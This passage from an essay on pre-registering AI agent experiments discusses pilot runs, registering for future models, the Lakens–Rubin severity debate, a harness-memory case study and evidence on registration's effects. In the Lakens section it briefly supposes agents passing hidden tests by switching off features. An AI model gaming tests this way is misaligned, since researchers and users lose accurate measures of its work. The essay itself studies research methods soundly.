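All these records begin at the freeze, but a researcher may have worked for months before it. Sakib built three versions of the simulated environment. In the first, random tool failures explained only 3 percent of the variation in the agent's rewards, while the prediction was at least 15 percent. After two redesigns, which also fixed several defects, they explained 33 to 38 percent at the start of training, and the registered hypothesis about this passed. Sakib reports the earlier failure and says that the mix of failures was tuned to make luck matter. Without that history, readers might think the result is a discovery about agents, when it largely reflects how Sakib built the environment.

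Cochran changed the study's main question after a pilot. The reorganization was supposed to spare the agent from loading a large index, but in the pilot the agent never loaded it. The agent guessed where each page was and opened it directly. Cochran therefore made answer quality the primary outcome instead of cost, which became secondary. This was a sensible use of a pilot, but a timestamp on the final plan would not have shown that the question had changed.

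Horton and colleagues' objection that cheap runs make registration pointless is strongest here. If anyone can repeat the whole study in a few hours, a researcher can keep running it until it works and then register it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes commitment more necessary, but that doesn't by itself prevent these earlier runs. She also compares the situation to meta-analysis, where registries have become widely accepted even though researchers can re-analyze the published literature at almost no cost.

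Vaccaro asks researchers to report a history of their pilot runs, including the prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They would also attest that data collection hasn't begun. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie on such a form, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier, especially if they must also share raw outputs.

Because runs are cheap, other people can repeat the study, which offers a different protection. Repetition guards well against luck, as the 120 new seeds in *Explore or Confirm?* showed, but poorly against results produced by the set-up itself. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged old peer reviews as AI-written only when it saw them in batches of ten. Anyone who reran that configuration would probably get much the same figure and might think they had confirmed the finding. Vaccaro makes a similar point about sharing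 code, which lets others repeat the final version but doesn't reveal earlier ones.

A pilot on a language model can weaken a pre-registration more than a pilot with people. A psychologist who tries out a questionnaire will register the study and then recruit different participants. An AI researcher may register the study and then give the same questions to the same model, sometimes with settings that remove most of the randomness. The registered runs can then be close to copies of the pilot, so the researcher is predicting something they have already seen.

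### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers experiment freely on current models, settle on a procedure, and register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released afterward. Because the release date is public, readers can see that the data came after the plan, unless the researchers had early access to the model.

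The rule has to be exact enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families, setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers, and deciding beforehand how to handle families that don't exist yet.

They tested the idea on the two tasks with no real effect (detecting AI-written peer reviews and comparing food logs), using 20 models and 11 configurations. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released. In the peer-review task, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared (73.9 percent), as did 32 of 44 in the food-log task (72.7 percent). Even if a researcher deliberately picked the most promising configuration, at least 60 percent disappeared.

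Thomas and colleagues then followed their own procedure. They registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the model released just before the registration, and six of them did not on Grok. This agrees with the earlier figures, though all seven comparisons involve the same two models.

In their full results for the food-log task, about 24 percent of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold for a false effect. Configurations that had produced a false effect with one model did so with the next 27 percent of the time, which is only slightly more often. Searching on the old model therefore gained the researcher almost nothing, which is the purpose of the procedure. The remaining false effects came mostly from the lenient threshold, and waiting for a new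 model can't fix that. In the peer-review task, 26 percent of the configurations that had produced a false effect with one model did so again with the next, compared with about 12 percent of combinations overall. Some configurations may well mislead researchers across several models in a row, although 23 cases are too few to be sure.

Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not protect against false effects in the same way. Four of the six models released after the registration still showed a false effect in at least one configuration, so a researcher free to search could have found one. As with any registration, a researcher could still register many plans in private and reveal only the successful one. AsPredicted, a registry with a short standard form, tries to block near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

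The wait for an eligible model is short. For a plan registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, it would have averaged 14.5 days, with a median of 10.3. The procedure also seems to preserve real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built food-log data with a true difference, a run on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run on the same model.

Both tasks ask a model to choose between two labels, so the figures may not apply to agents working through long tasks. The procedure also changes the estimand, because a researcher who wants to know whether notes help one particular model learns instead whether they help its successor. The successor might repair the fault every time with or without notes, and the plan for an agent study would need to cover that case, for instance by listing harder faults to use. Some questions can't be answered with a new model at all,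 such as how the saved versions of an existing model changed during its training.

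## Whether a test survives a change made after the results are seen

A researcher who finds a fault in the harness or the analysis code after seeing the results can't solve the problem by waiting for the next model. Leaving the fault in place may leave the result wrong, but correcting it may let the researcher's hopes influence the new result. Daniël Lakens, a methodologist at Eindhoven University of Technology, thinks a registered test can survive such a correction and is sometimes stronger for it. Mark Rubin of Durham University thinks readers can learn no more about a test's quality from a plan that allows such corrections than from no plan at all.

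### Severity

Both argue from severity, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo developed in the 1990s. A claim passes a severe test if the test would very probably have exposed it as false had it been false. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), on her blog Error Statistics, Mayo writes that the severity of a significance test in support of an effect equals one minus the p-value, provided that nobody searched for a good result.

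If the note-taking agent succeeds in all five runs with notes and fails in all five without them, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The claim that notes help then passes with a severity of about 0.996.

Severity depends on the claim being tested, and the same ten runs test a bolder claim less severely. If the true success rates were 80 percent with notes and 20 percent without, all five runs with notes would succeed and all five without would fail in about 11 percent of studies. The claim that notes raise the success rate by more than 60 points therefore has a severity of only about 0.89.

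Choices that depend on the results make it easier for a false claim to pass, which reduces the test's severity. Re-scoring one of the ten runs after seeing the results can raise the two-sided test's false-positive rate from 2.1 to 10.9 percent, which lowers the minimum severity of a significant result from about 0.98 to 0.89.

In a footnote to the Error Statistics post, Mayo argues that a researcher who dredges the data has done a poor job of separating real from spurious effects in that particular study. This answers the common objection that error rates describe a long series of studies and are of little use in judging a single one.

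However, Mayo doesn't think a hypothesis has to come before the data. She once found a dent in her 1976 Camaro and went looking for a car with a tail fin that matched it. The dent was both the source of her hypothesis and the evidence for it, but the wrong kind of fin was very unlikely to fit. The same reasoning can justify a bug fix. If anyone who reads the code can see that it was wrong, the correction doesn't depend on whether the researcher liked the result.

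Some statisticians reject severity. They hold that evidence depends only on how probable each rival hypothesis makes the data, so it doesn't matter when a researcher chose the hypothesis or why they stopped collecting data. Mayo replies that these choices still increase the chance of being misled, even if this measure of evidence doesn't reflect it.

### Lakens on deviations that help

Lakens justifies pre-registration by the severity of the test, because a dated plan lets other people see whether a researcher's choices made the test easier to pass. A deviation is therefore harmful only if it makes the test easier to pass. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) distinguishes five causes of deviations, and the examples here apply them to the note-taking study.

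| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A disk failure destroys the repaired program from one run |
| Error in the plan | The plan gives the number of runs as five in one place and six in another |
| Missing information | The plan doesn't cover a repair that passes the hidden tests only some of the time |
| Violated assumption | The runs turn out to share a cache, so they aren't independent |
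| Falsified auxiliary hypothesis | The hidden tests turn out not to notice a switched-off feature |

(An auxiliary hypothesis is a background belief that the test relies on, such as the belief that the hidden tests detect a bad repair.)

Lakens's textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* gives an example of a deviation that raises severity. Some participants turn out to have been too drunk to respond meaningfully, and the plan has no rule for excluding them. Most researchers would agree that leaving them out improves the test. The chapter also gives an example of a deviation that lowers severity. A researcher registers a two-sided test, gets a p-value of 0.08, and then decides that a one-sided test was appropriate all along, which halves the p-value to 0.04. Doing this whenever it helps raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 10 percent.

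Lakens distinguishes the severity of a test from the validity of its conclusion, meaning how close the conclusion is to the truth. A researcher may reasonably give up some severity to gain validity. For example, if agents have been passing the hidden tests by switching off features, choosing a new scoring rule after seeing the results makes the test less severe, but the claim it tests is more worth making.

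Lakens recommends that researchers report when, where and why they departed from the plan, and assess how each departure affected severity and, where relevant, validity. Readers can then accept or reject that assessment.

### Rubin's reply

The Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF registry, popularized the idea that a pre-registration is "a plan, not a prison". Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that treating a pre-registration this way defeats its purpose.

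His example concerns two tests for a difference between averages. A researcher registers Student's t-test, which assumes that both groups have the same spread. If the spreads are clearly unequal, the researcher will switch to Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume this. Any one study uses only one of these tests, but the same procedure repeated over many samples would use both.

Other samples would bring other surprises and lead to other sensible changes. Nobody can list them all, so the number of tests, k in the formula 1 − (1 − a)^k, is unknown. The false-positive rate and the severity are then unknown too, as they are for a study with no plan. Rubin applies this even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researcher would have changed the plan for different data. He has in mind reasonable changes that make the test more valid, not attempts to fish for results.

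Rubin thinks that judging only the test the researcher used in the end doesn't solve the problem. If the researcher would also change that test when the data called for it, its error rate is unknown too, and a test the researcher would never change will be invalid for some samples.

Rubin also disputes Lakens's appeal to Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists learn by trying to refute their theories. Popper measured a test's severity by dividing the probability of a result given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. On Rubin's reading of Popper, privately trying twenty analyses changes neither probability, so a dated plan gives readers no information about the test's severity.

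A reader who follows Rubin would give an adjustable plan no credit for severity. They would limit the conclusion to the one test in the paper and rely on criticism and further studies to find its faults. Rubin accepts that a plan helps if the researcher will stick to it whatever happens, but he expects this mainly in settings such as factory quality control, where people already understand the process well. (Mayo commented on an earlier version of the article and doesn't agree with all of it.)

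### Where each argument is weak

Rubin's formula gives the error rate for someone who runs k independent tests and reports any that come out significant. A researcher who changes tests for a good reason still uses one test per sample, so the error rate is an average of the rate in samples where they keep the registered test and the rate in samples where they change it. If both are 5 percent, so is the average. The rate rises only if the change is connected to the result. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose between two independent tests gets false positives 5 percent of the time, while someone who runs both and reports whichever is significant gets them 9.75 percent of the time.

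Changing an analysis after seeing the results often raises the false-positive rate, even when every change is legitimate, because people look for faults mainly after a disappointing result. Suppose a researcher accepts any significant result but checks the code after a non-significant one, finds a real bug half the time, and fixes it. If the corrected analysis is effectively a fresh, independent test, the false-positive rate is 5 percent plus half of 95 percent times 5 percent, or about 7.4 percent. Rubin is right that the exact figure is unknown, because nobody knows how often such a search would find a bug. But for one correction of this kind, the rate must be between 5 and 9.75 percent.

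A registered plan also lets a reader always go by the registered result, whatever the researcher concludes. This is a fixed procedure, and it has the error rate in the plan as long as the researcher reports the result and the test's assumptions hold. Rubin's conclusion therefore seems too strong for changes to the analysis, because the registered result is still available. It is more convincing for changes to the design, after which the data for the registered test may not exist. It is also convincing if an assumption has failed, because the registered error rate is then wrong too.

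The weak point in Lakens's position is that it depends on honest and complete reporting. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, found that only one of 27 studies disclosed every deviation. *Preregistration and Transparency* states that a registered test with a deviation will in practice be more severe than an unregistered one, but it gives no data for this. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, are more skeptical. They point out that a deviation can correct a bad plan or introduce choices that depend on the data, so neither registering a plan nor deviating from it determines whether a p-value is sound.

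Researchers can also easily find good reasons for a change after they see the results. Rubin discusses a case in which a researcher replaces one regression model with another. Mayo and the statistician David Cox would require a correction if the researcher switched because the second model gave a smaller p-value, but not if the researcher switched because it fit better. When the second model does both, readers can't tell which was the reason for the switch.

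### A study of what agents forget

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) reports two experiments in which nearly every kind of late change occurred. The experiments concern what a harness does when an agent's history grows too long for the model to read. Some harnesses drop the oldest turns, and others replace them with a summary. Some also send the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request, which Lencevicius calls native reasoning replay. Lencevicius froze the hypotheses, thresholds and main analyses on October 1, 2026, before the first paid run.

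The first experiment used short synthetic episodes built from 200 templates. Early in an episode, the agent learns a fact. After some routine steps, it must choose from ten options the action that matches the fact. In some episodes the agent can look the fact up again, and in others it can't. The main hypothesis was that dropping old turns lowers the success rate only when the agent can't look the fact up again.

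With its full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes with a lookup and all 200 without one. When the harness kept only the most recent turns, Luna again chose correctly in all 200 episodes with a lookup, but in only 15 of the 200 without one (7.5 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing). Dropping turns therefore lowered the success rate by 92.5 percentage points more when the agent couldn't recover the fact, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 89.5 to 95.5.

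Lencevicius acknowledges that part of this follows from the set-up, because an agent can't use a fact that the harness has deleted. The finding is that the agent made up for the loss completely whenever it could. A second hypothesis was that, if the fact survives, spreading an episode over many turns lowers the score by at most 5 points compared with putting it all in one prompt. The scores were 399 out of 400 with many turns and 400 out of 400 with a single prompt.

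The experiment also tested note-taking directly, by adding one sentence that invited the model to repeat anything it wanted to carry forward. When old turns were dropped and the model had no lookup, the added sentence raised success from 7.5 to 28.5 percent. The notes contained the fact in only 21.5 percent of episodes, but the model used it in all of those.

The second experiment used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. The benchmark comes with two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter, and the same model scores much higher with the Adapter. Lencevicius tried to find out why by going from one to the other in steps. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played four games under four configurations, with one counted run for each combination of game and configuration. Scores range from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent clears and how efficiently.

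| Configuration | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Summary of old turns, invites notes | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Summary, no invitation | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Adapter: summary, replayed reasoning, no invitation | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

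The gap between Standard and the Adapter is 62.59 points, and each step's share is the change in the mean at that step divided by the gap. Summarizing accounts for 0.860 of the gap, removing the invitation for −0.427, and replaying the reasoning for 0.567. These shares depend a good deal on the order of the steps, because replay's share includes recovering what the model lost when the invitation was removed. Summaries with notes came within 9 points of the Adapter without replay.

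Lencevicius had registered two competing predictions. Prediction A was that summarizing would account for at least a third of the gap, replay for at most half, and notes for almost nothing (no more than 0.10 either way). Prediction B was that replay would account for at least half. On these figures, B holds and A doesn't.

The paper lists its departures from the plan in a table with thirteen entries. Each gives the change, the dated record of it, and its effect on the paper. Three of them show how differently late changes can affect a verdict:

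| Change | Layer | What Lencevicius had seen | Verdict without the change | Verdict with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired fitting routine | Analysis | The results of the memory experiment | Both hypotheses inconclusive | Data support both |
| Larger summary budget and a replacement run | Design | How the failed runs ended and the levels they cleared | Neither prediction holds | B holds |
| No repeat runs | Design | Scores for Standard and the Adapter | Unknown | B holds, with one run per score |

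### The repaired fitting routine

Under the plan, a hypothesis in the memory experiment counted as supported only if a bootstrap test rejected the opposite claim and a separate statistical model supported the same conclusion. The program first returned "inconclusive" for both hypotheses because of limits in the code for the statistical model. For the main hypothesis, the routine that fits the model could take at most 100 steps, and it stopped three steps short of the required precision. For the hypothesis about conversations, the code did not fit the model because only one of the 200 templates showed any failures.

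Lencevicius raised the limit to 1,000 steps and allowed the other model to run with one varying template. Both verdicts became "supported", and the paper reports both the old and new verdicts.

This changed the analysis but not the logs or the estimand. Lencevicius knew the results and might never have looked for the limit if the first verdict had been favorable. Even so, a false hypothesis would still have had to pass the bootstrap test, so the change couldn't raise the false-positive rate above that test's rate. In this case, the registered threshold caps the inflation that Rubin treats as unknown.

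New data also support the main hypothesis. On October 18, eight days after the repair, Lencevicius registered a repeat of the experiment on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. When old turns were missing, this model succeeded in none of 200 episodes without a lookup and in all 200 with one. The bootstrap test and the model check both supported the hypothesis again, and this time the code was in place before the results.

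The other repair achieved less. Lencevicius points out that with only one varying template, the second check reproduces the raw difference, so only the bootstrap test supports that hypothesis. Lakens's approach handles this case well because it calls for assessing each change, whereas a blanket judgment about adjustable plans would treat the two repairs alike.

### The larger summary budget

Three runs of the configuration with summaries and no invitation ended early because the model failed to produce a summary. Four times in a row, it used its whole output budget of 8,192 tokens on reasoning and returned nothing. On October 10, Lencevicius raised the budget to 65,536 tokens for both summary configurations without replay and gave one of them a replacement run on the game FT09.

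That made three runs of the same configuration on the same game. Which of them counts decides the fate of prediction B:

| FT09 run, summary without invitation | Score | Replay share | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, ended in an error | 28.57 | 0.525 | Holds |
| Re-run, also ended in an error | 71.43 | 0.354 | Fails |
| Replacement with the larger budget | 18.06 | 0.567 | Holds |

Under the frozen rules, the re-run counts, which makes the replay share 0.354. Prediction A also fails, because the share for notes becomes −0.214, outside its limit of 0.10. The other fifteen scores are the same in every row, so B holds only if this run scores below about 35.

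The new budget is a design change because it affects what the runs contain. It also changes the estimand, because the step that adds replay now lowers the budget too. The reason for the change was sound, since a run in which the model has no room left to write a summary is weak evidence about the value of replayed reasoning. The benchmark's maintainers later removed the same limit because of the same failure. Lakens would probably treat the change as a response to a falsified auxiliary hypothesis (that 8,192 tokens were enough) and as a gain in validity.

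The effect on the test's severity is less clear. Lencevicius had seen that the re-run cleared five of six levels, so the decision to replace it could have depended on its result. But a larger budget should help the configuration without replay and make prediction B less likely to hold, so someone who wanted B to succeed would have had little reason to expect this change to help. The replacement still scored lower, using 219 actions to clear three levels. It's impossible to tell from one run whether the budget affected the score.

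The change was also incomplete, because three of the eight counted runs in the two summary configurations used the old budget, including both runs with notes that reached 100 points. Repeating all eight with the new budget would have made a cleaner comparison.

### The missing repeats

The plan called for a second run of every configuration and game. On October 9, Lencevicius dropped the second runs and several other parts of the study to save money. The cuts also limited the memory experiment to 200 templates, fewer than the 290 that the plan's power calculation required. The smaller sample did not undermine the verdicts, because the effect was very large.

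For the games, the test survived the change. Dropping the repeats changed the design but not the estimand, and it doesn't obviously favor either prediction, because neither summary configuration had run yet. But nobody can report the verdict under the original design, because the repeats were never run. Sixteen repeats would have cost about $390 at the average price of the 21 game runs that Lencevicius paid for, compared with $750 for the whole study.

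Lencevicius had already seen a repeat run produce a very different score. The first Standard run on FT09 hit the benchmark's 12-hour limit, and the model responded more than twice as slowly as in the pilot, so a registered rule required a re-run. The re-run was just as slow and also hit the limit, but it scored 18.11, compared with 58.17 for the first run.

Nobody broke the plan here, and the re-run counts because the rule says so. It still widened the gap between the harnesses from 52.6 to 62.6 points. Combining the two possible Standard scores with the re-run and the replacement from the other configuration gives four replay shares:

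| | Standard run scores 18.11 | Standard run scores 58.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary run scores 71.43 | 0.354 | 0.421 |
| Summary run scores 18.06 | 0.567 | 0.675 |

Neither prediction holds if replay's share of the gap is 0.354, but a share of 0.675 passes the registered two-thirds threshold for replay to dominate the gap. Both figures come from the same model and the same games, and they differ only in which of two runs counts in two of the sixteen cells.

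Lencevicius calculated the confidence interval for the replay share, 0.000 to 0.960, by resampling the four games, so it doesn't directly measure how much results vary between repeated runs. Two runs that differ by 40 points suggest a standard deviation of about 28. Variation of that size in a single cell would move the replay share by about 0.11, and prediction B passed its threshold by only 0.067. An estimate from two runs is very rough, but the true standard deviation would have to be much smaller before anyone could trust the verdict on B.

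### Reporting both results

*Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (2022) recommends that researchers who change their methods give the reason and, if possible, report the results of both methods. The dispute between Lakens and Rubin helps explain why this is good advice. The registered analysis has a stated error rate, which answers much of Rubin's objection. The changed analysis may be more valid, and readers can judge it by the reason for the change, as Lakens recommends. If the two results agree, the change does not affect the conclusion.

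If the registered and changed analyses disagree, the researcher shouldn't be free to choose between them. Accepting a success on either one raises the false-positive rate, even if the paper reports both, so a positive verdict should require success on both. If the note-taking result becomes significant only after the researcher re-scores a run, the registered test didn't find an effect, and the new result is a reason to run another study.

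The harness study follows the rule closely. Lencevicius gives the replay share under the frozen rules, names the run responsible for the difference, and warns in the abstract that the share depends on it. Lencevicius also reports a secondary comparison of every run after its first 150 actions. There the replay share is 0.711 with the replacement run and 0.464 with the run it replaced, so the outcome again depends on which of the two runs is used. Under the stricter standard, which requires agreement, prediction B is unresolved.

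Applying the same standard to the repaired routine would leave both hypotheses "inconclusive", which seems too harsh because the original program never finished its second check and so produced no contrary result. A researcher can reasonably adopt the corrected verdict when the original program failed to run properly, the repair can't raise the error rate above the registered threshold, and anyone can confirm the fault.

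Reporting both results doesn't help much when one run decides between them, because readers learn that the verdict is fragile but not which verdict is right. The frozen rules select the FT09 run that scored 71.43, but this doesn't make 71.43 a better estimate of the configuration's usual score. That run ended in an error, and its replacement is only one more sample. If the standard deviation really is about 28, eight more runs of that configuration would estimate its average FT09 score with a standard error of about 10 points. At the average price of runs in the two summary configurations, they would cost roughly $145.

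A plan can deal with this by requiring that a positive verdict still hold if any single run is re-scored. Of the outcomes that pass the registered test in the note-taking study, only five successes against none would meet this requirement. Adding it would reduce the chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 80 percent: that chance would fall from 38 to 11 percent.

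## How often registered plans are kept and what registration achieves

Outsiders who compared registered plans with published papers in psychology and economics found that researchers often changed the plan without saying so. Readers usually assume that a paper mentions any such change. The evidence is mixed on whether registration makes published results more trustworthy. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of people.

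### Plans and papers in psychology

In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* introduced a badge for articles with a registered plan, although nobody reviewed the plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues examined all 23 articles that carried the badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans between them, and 11 were unusable. For four, it wasn't clear which document was the final plan. The other seven lacked basic details, and six of those didn't include a statistical analysis.

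Two raters compared the remaining 27 plans with the published studies on six points. Two studies followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the authors didn't fully disclose. Deviations were most common in three parts of the plan:

| Part of the plan | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | Not fully disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
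| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion rules | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some of these deviations were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and reported it. Claesen and colleagues didn't assess how much each deviation mattered, so their figures don't show how many of the studies are unreliable. They also counted a study as following its plan when the plan was too vague to check, which favored studies with vague plans.

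The researchers gave various reasons for not reporting changes to their registered plans. Some had changed an analysis because a reviewer suggested it. Several thought steps such as removing duplicate internet addresses were too routine to mention. A researcher who tests agents might think the same about retrying a failed model call, but with ten runs a single retry can change the conclusion.

*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (Van den Akker et al., 2023) compared the hypotheses in 459 registrations with those in the resulting articles. In 52 percent of the studies the article left out at least one registered hypothesis, in 57 percent it added one, and in 18 percent it changed the direction of a prediction. No article promoted a secondary hypothesis to a primary one, the equivalent of switching outcomes in a trial.

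Van den Akker and colleagues didn't find enough evidence that added or changed hypotheses were significant more often than the rest, although they had expected researchers to add hypotheses that had worked. They probably had too little data to run the same test on omitted hypotheses, so it remains possible that researchers dropped the ones that failed.

Preregistration practice may not be improving much. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) assessed 300 studies and found that plans often lacked methodological detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. Newer plans were no more detailed than older ones, and papers didn't follow them any more closely. Longer templates typically produced plans that another researcher could carry out, which gives some support to detailed forms such as Vaccaro's. A review of 20 gambling studies,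 which Claesen and colleagues cite, did find improvement between 2017 and 2020, but 65 percent of those studies still had undisclosed deviations.

### Registered hypotheses without results

In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) took randomized trials from the American Economic Association's registry and searched for the result of each registered hypothesis. Eight to nine years after registration, 58 percent of the hypotheses had no available result.

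Of the results found, 64 percent were null, so economists don't publish only their successes, although the share of nulls could be even higher among the missing results.

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then ran an experiment on the trials' authors. They sent one group an email encouraging them to report their results, with a blank form. They sent two other groups a form that already listed each hypothesis and the closest result the researchers had found, and also offered one of these groups 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500. The blank form had no effect on the share of hypotheses with results. The prefilled forms raised it by about 6 percentage points, and the offer of assistance or money did not raise it further.

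The newly reported results had the same mix of null and significant findings as those already available. This suggests that the authors weren't mainly hiding null results, but about nine-tenths of the missing results remained unreported, and their mix could be different.

Authors also explained why they had no results for 653 of the hypotheses. About half had no data because the intervention had failed or never happened, or because nobody had collected the outcome. For another 20 percent, they had the data but hadn't done the analysis, and for 19 percent they thought the study had too little power.

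In an agent study, no participants drop out, and a researcher can usually repeat a failed session within days. If a registered hypothesis is missing from the paper, the researcher is therefore more likely to have chosen to leave it out.

### Whether registered studies report different results

If registration stops researchers from searching for significant results, registered studies should report fewer of them. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by pairing 193 registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones from the same years on similar topics.

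| | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results that were positive | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The differences in power analyses and sample sizes were statistically significant, but the difference in effect sizes wasn't. Registered studies were larger and better planned, but they reported positive results just as often.

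This is weaker evidence against registration than it looks. For the registered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted results only for registered hypotheses. For the unregistered studies, they counted every result in the results section except checks and results labeled exploratory. They think including minor results lowered the unregistered figure. Earlier surveys that looked only at a paper's main or first hypothesis had put that figure between 79 and 96 percent. More than half of registered studies also leave out at least one registered hypothesis, and a hypothesis the paper never mentioned couldn't be counted as a negative result.

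The estimate is also imprecise. Converted to percentages, its 99 percent confidence interval for the share of positive results in registered studies ranges from about 55 to 79 percent, compared with 68 percent in unregistered ones.

(The comparison also departed from its own plan. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered predictions of no effect, because their method for the unregistered papers assumed that every hypothesis predicted one. They reported the result both ways, with p-values of 0.96 and 0.98.)

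Other comparisons did find a difference. In a 2019 survey of psychology, Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64 percent of registered publications and 79 percent of unregistered ones, and typical effects were less than half as large in the registered group. But some of their registered publications were Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist, so registration may not explain the whole difference. Vaccaro cites this survey among the early evidence that the reforms are working. The survey fits that description, but the evidence from the field as a whole does not once the 193 pairs are included.

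*Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measurements to psychological traits, also points toward an effect of registration. At least one significant association appeared in 81 percent of the 26 registered studies and 97 percent of the 489 unregistered ones. The groups had similar sample sizes. However, only five registered studies had no significant result, and three of the 26 were replications, which may find fewer effects for other reasons.

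### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, offer a possible explanation for the mixed results, which is that many registered studies have no pre-analysis plan setting out the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Of these articles, 83 were registered, but only 44 of those had a plan. The economists' registry requires only an outline of the study, and the plan is optional.

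Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. They compared the number of results just past the significance threshold with the number just short of it. The first number will be larger if researchers p-hack or if journals reject results that narrowly miss the threshold. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that registration by itself made a difference, but the excess just past the 5 percent threshold was smaller where researchers had also filed a plan.

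They used a lenient definition of registration, counting any study registered before the trial ended. Only 29 articles had registered before the trial began, so many of the 83 would not count as pre-registered if that means a record made before the data exist. Even these 29 showed a bump near the threshold.

The benefit of a detailed plan may also come partly from who writes one, since careful economists may be more likely both to file a plan and to avoid p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. They also describe their own study as exploratory, because they can't prove they posted their plan before doing any analysis.

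The evidence from medicine is similarly divided. Kaplan and Irvin compared trials published before and after 2000 and found signs that registration had somewhat reduced publication bias (cited in Maziarz 2026, *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*). In an unpublished study cited by Brodeur and colleagues, Fang and Humphreys compared p-values from before and after medical journals began to require registration, and found no change near the significance thresholds.

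### The skeptics

In a blog post, the psychologist Luke Conway used the comparison of 193 pairs to ask whether science should get rid of the pre-registration movement. Advocates objected, and he asked them for their best evidence. In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, Conway (2026) now accepts that registration can have a small but important role, though he still sees no case for making it central to psychology.

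He argues that advocates have exaggerated the replication crisis, and that without a crisis registration has no problem to solve. He also thinks that registration hasn't passed a manipulation check, a test of whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change. He objects when people let one registered replication outweigh hundreds of older studies, which he believes has happened in research on cognitive dissonance.

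Part of the case for registration is arithmetic and doesn't depend on psychology's record. Re-scoring even one of ten runs after seeing the results can make false positives several times as common. But arithmetic can't show how often researchers re-score runs or whether a registered plan stops them, so Conway is right to ask for evidence.

On the manipulation check, the surveys of psychology papers mostly support Conway. A plan can't have restricted researchers much if they departed from it without telling anyone. In a 2024 passage that Maziarz quotes, Lakens argued that it was too early to test whether registration reduces bias while so many plans were vague and deviations were common. This is a good reason neither to conclude that registration fails nor to claim that comparisons of published papers show it works. The economics study addresses Conway's objection better, because it separates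 detailed plans from bare registrations and finds a difference.

Conway's objection about weight also seems right. Registration limits only one source of error, so a registered study can still be small or badly confounded. The note-taking study has so little power that a null result from it shouldn't outweigh several larger unregistered experiments.

Maziarz, a philosopher at Jagiellonian University, argues that even researchers who write a perfect plan and follow it can choose the design they expect to give a novel result. He calls this pre-hacking. Journals reward results that differ from the existing literature, and results often depend on small choices of design and analysis, so researchers who know their field can guess which variant to register. In a drug trial, for example, the drug may look better when compared with a sugar pill than with a placebo that imitates its side effects,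 and a sponsor can register the sugar pill. If many teams did this, the literature would contain carefully registered studies that contradict each other.

(He also gives 7 percent as the share of Claesen's studies that deviated from their plans, when it is the share that didn't.)

Agent experiments look especially open to pre-hacking. Vaccaro's anchoring test gave results in both directions depending on the model, prompt and question, and anyone can find out which combinations give which result for a few dollars. In the note-taking study, a researcher who had noticed that notes help with faults involving many files could register a test that uses a fault of that kind. The test would keep its error rate, and the result would probably be true.

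Registration doesn't prevent the researcher from claiming too broadly that notes help agents in general, but readers can see from a precise plan exactly which fault, model and prompt the claim rests on. If two registered studies get different results, readers can compare their designs to look for the cause, which is difficult when neither team has recorded what it tried. Readers could also learn from a history of pilot runs that the researcher had already tried other faults.

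Maziarz doubts that better records are enough. He suggests alternatives, including testing only treatments with effects large enough to survive changes in design, and analyzing many specifications together, much as a specification curve does.

### Who checks the plan

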